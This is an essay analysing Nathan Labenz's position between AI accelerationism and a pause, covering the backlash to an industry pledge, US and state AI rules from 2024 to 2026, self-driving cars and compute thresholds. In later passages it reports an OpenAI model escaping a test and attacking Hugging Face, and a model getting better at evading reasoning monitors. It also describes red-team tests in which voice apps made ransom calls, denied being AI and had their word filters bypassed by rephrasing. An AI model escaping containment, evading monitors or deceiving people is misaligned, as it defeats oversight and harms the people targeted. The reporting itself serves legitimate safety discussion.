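Labenz expected such a mild document to get a few likes and disappear, but Andreessen reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not". The investor Balaji Srinivasan wrote that he liked many of the people involved but rejected their "philosophy of capitulation", and promised to fight government control over computing power "with everything we have". Some founders cancelled meetings with the signatories, and one chief executive thanked the signatories for a helpful list of people "to not accept money from". According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the founders who cancelled said such statements endangered open-source research and contributed to regulatory capture, in which big companies shape rules that their smaller rivals can't afford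 to follow.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected on technical grounds that nobody can *ensure* the safety of a general-purpose model, since people can put it to any use, and that trying to would probably reduce safety. This is a good argument against guaranteeing a model's safety, but a weaker one against testing it. Others pointed out that venture capitalists have no particular skill at auditing AI. Taneja replied the next day that open source was important, that internal governance was different from regulation, and that he would help founders of small companies get a hearing in Washington.

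Labenz's co-host, Erik Torenberg, gave the fullest defence of the objectors, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Discourse Deranged*. He said they saw the pledge as a Trojan horse, because a list of best practices would give some body the standing to judge who is responsible, and that body might later get legal power to decide who may innovate. He asked listeners to imagine the 1990s with a committee that had to approve every new website. He also thought the industry had already tried being reasonable. Social media executives apologised for their mistakes in the 2010s, and in his view critics took the apologies as admissions and "absolutely dominated" the executives.

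Labenz answered that no such committee for websites ever existed, and that the only federal rule on advanced AI was the executive order's reporting requirement. He asked whether the objectors, if they were sure AI was safe, would accept working under American product liability law, which already makes manufacturers liable for harm their products cause. Torenberg conceded that accelerationists would do better to publish standards of their own.

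Money was also involved. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) points out that everyone in this fight was a venture capitalist, and that venture capitalists advertise their values to attract startups. Labenz told Wiblin that Andreessen's stance might be bad politics but good for "deal flow", the supply of ambitious founders who want a firm's money. The cancelled meetings suggest Labenz was right, since founders were choosing investors by their attitude to the pledge.

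### Two predictions

Based on this episode, Labenz predicted that belligerence would invite regulation. Politicians already regretted letting social media grow unchecked, and he expected them to conclude that the technology industry couldn't be trusted when they heard people in it swear at others for writing down best practices. The musician Grimes had made the same argument to e/acc's founders in March 2023, telling them that they were frightening people and that powerful people were watching.

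Wiblin worried that someone would use AI to shut down important computer systems or create a pandemic, and that public opinion would "turn on a dime", leading the government to crack down far too hard even if nobody was especially to blame. He therefore thought that people who feared government overreach should want narrow rules against those particular disasters. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had made a similar argument, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Critch argued that if AI ever became so dangerous that only an authoritarian lockdown could control it, governments would impose one or lose control altogether, so anyone who values liberty should want lighter measures early.

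The two predictions concern different parts of one sum:

P(crackdown) = P(disaster) × P(crackdown | disaster) + P(no disaster) × P(crackdown | no disaster)

Wiblin thinks a disaster would probably lead to a government crackdown, so he wants to make a disaster less likely. Labenz thinks rude opposition makes a crackdown more likely even without a disaster. The rules that followed between 2024 and 2026 didn't result from a disaster of the kind Wiblin described, so they are evidence about Labenz's prediction but don't test Wiblin's.

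### Whose side was the public on?

Labenz's prediction depends partly on his claim that the public wanted government action across party lines. He based this on a general sense of the polls. He compared AI to legalising marijuana, which wins about 60 to 40 in American ballot measures even where elections between the parties are close.

More recent polls support him on the public's mood. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. That eight-to-one split is far more lopsided than opinion on marijuana. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) found the same balance of opinion in all five surveys it compared. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73%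 of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Wiblin cautions that people are nervous about most new things, even a block of flats that might shade their house. It's hard to tell from a poll whether people have a considered fear of AI or a general dislike of change. The comparison with marijuana also has a weakness. Supporters of legalisation could put that one question on a ballot and win, but voters who think AI is moving too fast have to choose between candidates who also differ on taxes, immigration and abortion, so a politician can ignore a large majority on AI and still win.

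### What happened from 2024 to 2026

Accelerationists took up electoral politics soon after the interview. In December 2023 Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz announced that their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would start donating to candidates. He called the firm "non-partisan, one-issue voters" who would support anyone who favoured an optimistic technological future and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off" important technologies. Both men backed Donald Trump in 2024.

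| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on his first day back in office |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz and other backers launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million |
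| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws; New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, a law similar to California's |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on government access to new models; the Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models |

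The accelerationists can make a good case from the first two rows. They fought the Biden order, which lasted less than 15 months, and SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser on AI. Labenz had hoped that the don't-tread-on-me faction was "self-discrediting", but the firm evidently wasn't embarrassed, since on 1 January 2026 it reissued a 2023 podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

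Labenz wrongly treated the government as one audience whose trust the industry could win or lose. The officials who might have taken offence in 2023 were out of office by early 2025, and accelerationists had helped to elect their replacements. It's harder to say how much the belligerence contributed. Andreessen Horowitz also had money, lobbyists and respectable arguments about small companies and open source, and it could have used all of them politely. Even if Leading the Future's candidates won a string of elections, its $100 million could be the reason, so the victories wouldn't show whether the insults helped.

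The proposed ten-year block on state AI laws would have been the accelerationists' biggest victory, but it lost by 98 votes in a Senate controlled by Trump's own party. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to it, and some senators worried about losing state laws that protect children and musicians. Of all these events, this defeat came closest to a backfire. But opponents united against the proposal itself, and they probably would have done so however politely it was made.

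California's SB 53 doesn't fit Labenz's prediction well either. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed much of it. The law is milder than the vetoed bill, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. An accelerationist could say that fighting the first bill produced a milder second one, while a supporter of regulation could answer that California still has a law and that New York then followed it. Both would be right, and Andreessen's tone isn't needed to explain what happened.

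The strongest federal action came from the administration that accelerationists had helped elect. Trump's order of June 2026 set out a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. Biden's order had required developers to report on their largest models, a much lighter demand than withdrawing them.

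The action against Anthropic fits Critch's argument better than the idea that officials were punishing the industry for its rudeness. An administration that came to office opposed to AI rules still intervened once the models were powerful enough, without waiting for a catastrophe. Anthropic would also have been an odd company to punish for rudeness, because it had endorsed SB 53 and generally speaks well of regulation.

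A better argument that opposing all regulation backfired rests on the lack of written rules more than on tone. Congress had passed no law setting out when the government may hold back a model, what evidence it needs or how a company can appeal. Officials therefore improvised with export controls, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A statute would at least have given companies a rule they could read, though it might not have prevented the June action, since the Commerce Department would have kept its export powers anyway. People who feared arbitrary government in 2023 had good reason to want written limits on those powers, but by opposing every rule they also opposed the ones that might have protected them.

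## What middle position does Labenz hold, and does it stand up?

Labenz wants people to adopt existing AI faster and wants the companies building the most powerful models to slow down. He reconciles the two by separating systems built for one purpose from general ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says a self-driving car is "not going to start doing science one day by surprise". He calls a system that can do science and pursue any long-range goal "a whole different kind of animal". He hoped that holding both views in public would set an example, but he admitted that he didn't "have any real answers" to the hostility between the two camps.

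### Self-driving cars

Labenz argues that human drivers already kill people at random, so a self-driving car that kills fewer is an improvement even if it sometimes hurts someone unfairly. His evidence in 2023 was thin, consisting of the manufacturers' own safety figures and a long road trip in a borrowed Tesla, which gave control back to him when a thunderstorm started. He recognised that such handovers make the safety figures look better, since the software can leave the worst conditions to a person.

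Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, so they provide a better test. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees. It found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The 85% figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare (the plausible range is 39% to 99%). The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars prevent deaths, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death.

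Cruise, Waymo's main rival in 2023, did much worse. A hit-and-run driver in an ordinary car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived, though Wiblin spoke of a fatality, and Labenz was wrong to say that a recklessly driven ambulance had set off the accident. California then suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had withheld video of the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

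Wiblin complained that one accident could delay a technology that saves lives overall. He has a point, but regulators can only compare self-driving cars with human drivers if companies report crashes honestly, so Cruise's concealment was a good reason to suspend the company.

### Harder cases

AI doctors don't fit neatly on either side of Labenz's line, because they have one job but developers usually build them from general language models. Labenz wants them anyway, though in 2023 he thought a human should still approve treatment. By February 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*, he was arguing against rules that would stop ChatGPT from giving medical advice, which he considered protectionism for doctors. So he is happy for people to use a general model widely if it isn't too powerful.

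Single-purpose systems can also do a lot of harm. Labenz is angry that American police have arrested people because face recognition software picked them out, without checking whether they could have been at the scene. Suppose police search a million photographs, one per person, with software that wrongly matches one face in 100,000. They will get about ten false matches and at most one correct one, so a match alone is poor grounds for an arrest. Labenz wouldn't ban the software, but he wants police to look for other evidence before making an arrest. The final version of the EU's AI Act includes a similar rule.

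He also tells parents to be wary of AI companions. He had interviewed the head of Replika, an app that offers a virtual friend, and learned that lonely people had become attached to even its crude early versions. He was glad if it helped them. But a better companion could compete with a child's real friendships, and a company under pressure to grow has a reason to make it addictive. Wiblin wondered whether this was any worse than playing World of Warcraft all day, then answered that a friend who is always polite gives a child no practice with difficult people. Labenz thinks healthier designs are possible, such as an AI that coaches a group of human friends through their workouts.

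Labenz admits that he has mostly avoided thinking about autonomous weapons. He expects an arms race to push humans out of the decision to fire, because they are the slowest part of the system. He would rather risk China breaking an agreement than guarantee that both countries end up with such weapons. He was pleased because he mistakenly believed that Biden and Xi had just agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Their 2023 meeting produced a plan for talks on AI, and they did not affirm human control of nuclear weapons until November 2024.

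Labenz's distinction helps people judge whether they might lose control of a system, but it is incomplete. A killer drone won't start doing science, yet it is dangerous even when it works as intended, so people also need to consider what a system is meant to do and who is using it.

For everyday harms, Labenz favours two modest rules. An AI must identify itself as one, an idea he takes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and ordinary product liability should apply, which he thought was "probably enough" to deal with harmful products. He added that AI should have no right to free speech. His position is partly supported by a Florida case in which a mother sued after her 14-year-old son used Character.AI's companions and then killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.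 The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. Labenz therefore wants something stronger than liability for the most powerful models.

### Regulating the largest training runs

He would have governments supervise the biggest training projects and leave researchers and application developers alone. His reason is partly practical. In 2023 training a frontier model took tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place. By his figures, Nvidia's best chip cost about $30,000 and drew 700 watts. For 20,000 chips, that gives

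20,000 × $30,000 = $600 million

20,000 × 700 watts = 14 megawatts

Few companies can afford this, and a government can see the building and its electricity use. But one desktop computer is enough to adapt a model that anyone can download. Labenz thought that trying to police ordinary users would create a black market, or lead people to pool their home computers and train a powerful model that nobody controlled.

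Biden's executive order used this approach, and Labenz praised its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. He also liked a clause that set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. He reasoned that AI will surpass people at reading DNA sooner than at language, because no human can read DNA fluently. This is another exception to his main distinction, since a model that handles only DNA is narrow but might help someone design a pathogen.

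Wiblin calls the smallest rule that fixes a specific problem a "keyhole solution". Requiring police to find other evidence before an arrest is a good example. A compute threshold is less precise, because it covers every large model, whether or not that model can do the harm people fear.

Labenz also appealed to employees of AI companies. OpenAI's staff had just helped restore Altman by threatening to leave, and he told them they might one day need to use the same power to change the company's course. He warned that "I was just doing my job" doesn't age well. But employees often own shares in their company, so they can lose a lot of money by slowing it down.

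His own later testing makes his proposal to leave application developers alone look weaker. He describes the testing in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast* (mid-2024). He and a few volunteers tried apps that clone voices and make phone calls. He uploaded celebrities' voices and told the apps to demand ransoms or blackmail people, and the cloning worked immediately about nine times in ten. Some apps would also deny being AI if he told them to. When he reported the ransom calls, developers blocked the word "ransom" and perhaps a few others, but he could still get through by rephrasing. None of this required a new frontier model. Labenz hoped that private reports, followed if necessary by public embarrassment, would make developers more careful.

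### "Adoption accelerationist, hyperscaling pauser"

By then Labenz was calling himself an "adoption accelerationist, hyperscaling pauser". Hyperscaling means training models with ten or a hundred times more computing power than the last ones. He thought AI had entered a "sweet spot", powerful enough to be very useful but too weak to escape human control. People were using only a fraction of what it could already do, so society could gain a lot without making it much more powerful.

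His best example was Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. OpenAI gave a version of GPT-4 extra legal training for Harvey. Labenz recalled that evaluators preferred the result more than 90% of the time, and guessed that the extra training had added only 10% to 20% to the original computing cost.

Labenz thought one more generation of scaling would probably be safe. He suggested a short pause, either immediately or after that generation, to give researchers time to understand what happens inside the models. He was willing to chain himself to a fence at some point, "but not quite yet".

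"One more generation" turned out to be hard to identify. OpenAI withdrew the much larger GPT-4.5, while GPT-5 improved mainly through further training. A pause on hyperscaling in 2024 could have stopped GPT-4.5, the less important model, without stopping much of the progress in reasoning.

The sweet spot may also be over. Labenz had defined it partly by models being unable to break out of their environments. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, recorded on 4 August 2026, he and Zvi Mowshowitz discuss an OpenAI model that got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Mowshowitz stresses that the test environment had internet access and that nobody checked on it for a week. The escape is therefore evidence of OpenAI's carelessness as much as of the model's ability, but a model that attacks another company's website during a test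 is still not comfortably under control.

It is also unclear how long the pause would have needed to last. In 2024 Labenz expected that within a year or two researchers would have a pretty good sense of which concepts a model was using. In early 2026 he said that people still lacked a solid understanding of how AIs work internally. A pause of a year or two might therefore have ended without the understanding he hoped for.

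### Objections to the pause

Training methods keep improving, so a fixed limit on computing power gets weaker every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. A result that takes 10^26 operations today would then take, two years later,

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

A company could replace the 20,000-chip cluster with about 560 of Labenz's chips running for the same time. They would cost $17 million and draw 0.4 megawatts, so they would be much easier to hide.

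Labenz replied in 2024 that hobbyists would still need vast amounts of data and the skill of the best research teams, so outsiders would take years to catch up. That is reasonable, but the leading companies already have the data and the teams, so better methods could let them build stronger models without crossing the threshold. Mowshowitz suggests tightening the limit as AI speeds up a company's research, so that the company could put fewer resources into training its next frontier model. He accepts that counting chips is a crude measure, but thinks training is at least easy to identify.

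Models that anyone can download create a further problem. Labenz warned in 2026 that if a company releases the wrong one, nobody can take it back. He thought that by 2025 the best of these models came from China. Mowshowitz supposes, for the sake of argument, that Chinese developers are seven months behind the frontier. If that is roughly right, supervising the frontier may delay the uncontrolled spread of similar abilities by less than a year.

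The two halves of Labenz's slogan can also conflict. When more people pay for AI, companies have more money to train bigger models. In 2025 Labenz cited the industry's growing revenue as a sign that progress was on trend. In 2024 he had answered that companies could use their chips to serve customers instead of training bigger models. They could, but they have little reason to limit training unless a rule or an agreement also restrains their rivals. Without such a limit, faster adoption could bring the dangerous models sooner.

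Accelerationists object that people would die because of a delay. Mowshowitz replies with a thought experiment in which people can only use AI that is three months behind the best, in exchange for a much lower risk of disaster. He thinks almost anyone would accept, because they would get the same future three months later, but a patient who died during those months would not get that future. Labenz's version of a pause is easier to defend against the objection, because hospitals could keep introducing existing AI throughout. In 2025 he guessed that, even if progress stopped, people could automate 50% to 80% of work over the next five to ten years. If that is even roughly right, a short pause would delay only part of the benefit.

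Another objection is that China would catch up. Labenz answers that America leads by only months, which is too little time to solve the safety problems anyway. "The real aliens in this situation are the AIs, not the Chinese", he says, and he suggests a jointly run laboratory where researchers from both countries could work on sensitive problems. This is a good argument against relying on a race, but it doesn't show that China would stop. America could reasonably pause for a few weeks without China's agreement, but probably not for a year. Mowshowitz adds that Chinese developers learn partly from released American models, so a slowdown in America would probably slow them too.

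The most serious objection is that a model can't be useful without also being dangerous. Labenz conceded in 2024 that this could have been true, but pointed to GPT-4 as evidence that it wasn't for models at that level. Separating usefulness from danger may be harder in stronger models. In August 2026 he and Mowshowitz discussed a way of training a model so that its developer can withhold a dangerous subject from some users. Mowshowitz doubted that the subject would stay withheld once someone trained the model further, or that every company releasing downloadable models would choose to weaken its own product. Labenz replied that in China the choice might not be the company's, because the government already reviews models before release. Filters on a finished model have a drawback too, because they can block legitimate research. Mowshowitz defends Anthropic's broad biology filters even if over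 99% of the requests they block are legitimate, because he thinks preventing a pandemic matters more than the lost research.

### How his views changed

Labenz and Torenberg discussed the slogan in October 2025 on the podcast of Andreessen's firm. According to The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, Labenz called it "my old mantra" and said he had been using it less. He still wished for the slower path, in which people spent years fitting existing AI to particular jobs, but he expected sudden leaps. He was more worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. OpenAI had reported that its o3 model could do about 40% of a set of coding tasks from its research engineers, up from a few per cent for earlier models.

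In February 2026 Labenz put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 90%, the same range he had given in 2024. A range that wide commits him to little more than the view that both outcomes are possible. He had become somewhat more hopeful, though, because Claude seemed to understand human values better than he had once thought possible and no single system was far more powerful than the rest. He knew of nothing that would reliably solve the whole problem, so he favoured using several partial defences at once.

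Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one task in 1,000, and two separate monitors each miss one attempt in ten. If the monitors fail independently, the chance of harm is

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

But a model that can fool one monitor may well fool the other, and then the chance is close to one in 10,000. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that, in some tests, the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

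Labenz still opposed most of the AI rules he expected politicians to propose, but he wanted government to restrain the race between companies and reduce the most extreme risks. He rejected nationalisation because he didn't trust the people who would be in charge. In 2023 he had thought the Defense Department's AI principles were decent, but now he was backing Anthropic in a dispute with the department over limits on its use of Claude, including for mass surveillance.

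Some of the defences Labenz recommends resemble those in d/acc, a rival middle position. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023, the day Labenz and Wiblin recorded their interview. The "d" stands mainly for defence. Buterin wants to speed up technology that helps people protect themselves without giving a central authority more power, such as secure software and better protection against disease. Labenz recommends provably secure software, vaccines that scientists can design quickly, and testing wastewater for new pathogens. Buterin's approach gives a clearer answer on autonomous weapons, while Labenz's is more useful for self-driving cars, which have little to do with attack or defence. Both are hard to apply to biology, because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a pathogen.

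By August 2026 Labenz was asking Mowshowitz when it would be time to campaign for a global pause. Mowshowitz said it would be when AI was about to automate AI research on a large scale, or when misuse became impossible to defend against. Labenz replied that he couldn't define recursive self-improvement well enough to write an agreement about it. He wasn't sure, for instance, whether a model making itself cheaper to run should count. He suggested narrower deals, such as a promise by the leading companies to go six months without training models on how much money the models can make.

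Mowshowitz thought any serious slowdown had to restrict training and the use of unreleased models. Delaying public releases could make things worse, because companies would keep using their best models internally to build the next ones.

### The call to slow down

Labenz's appeal to laboratory staff got a partial answer that summer, when AI company employees called for slower progress, but not a complete stop, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Dean Ball, who signed it and works at OpenAI, wrote that the slowdown would be temporary and that progress would still be much faster than it was at the time.

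Anthropic and OpenAI published statements of support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the letter, but Altman did not. Mowshowitz thinks Altman wanted to avoid adding to the suspicion that the letter was a marketing stunt, and notes that Altman had already spoken in Washington about the need to pace AI.

The letter's request was more modest than Labenz's 2024 suggestion that companies stop scaling for a while. Signing it didn't require a company to train less, and a company that slowed down alone could fall behind its rivals.

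Mowshowitz would start with an antitrust waiver, the easiest first step he can think of. It would let the companies test each other's models and agree on safety measures, which their lawyers would otherwise forbid. He would then open the same channels to China.
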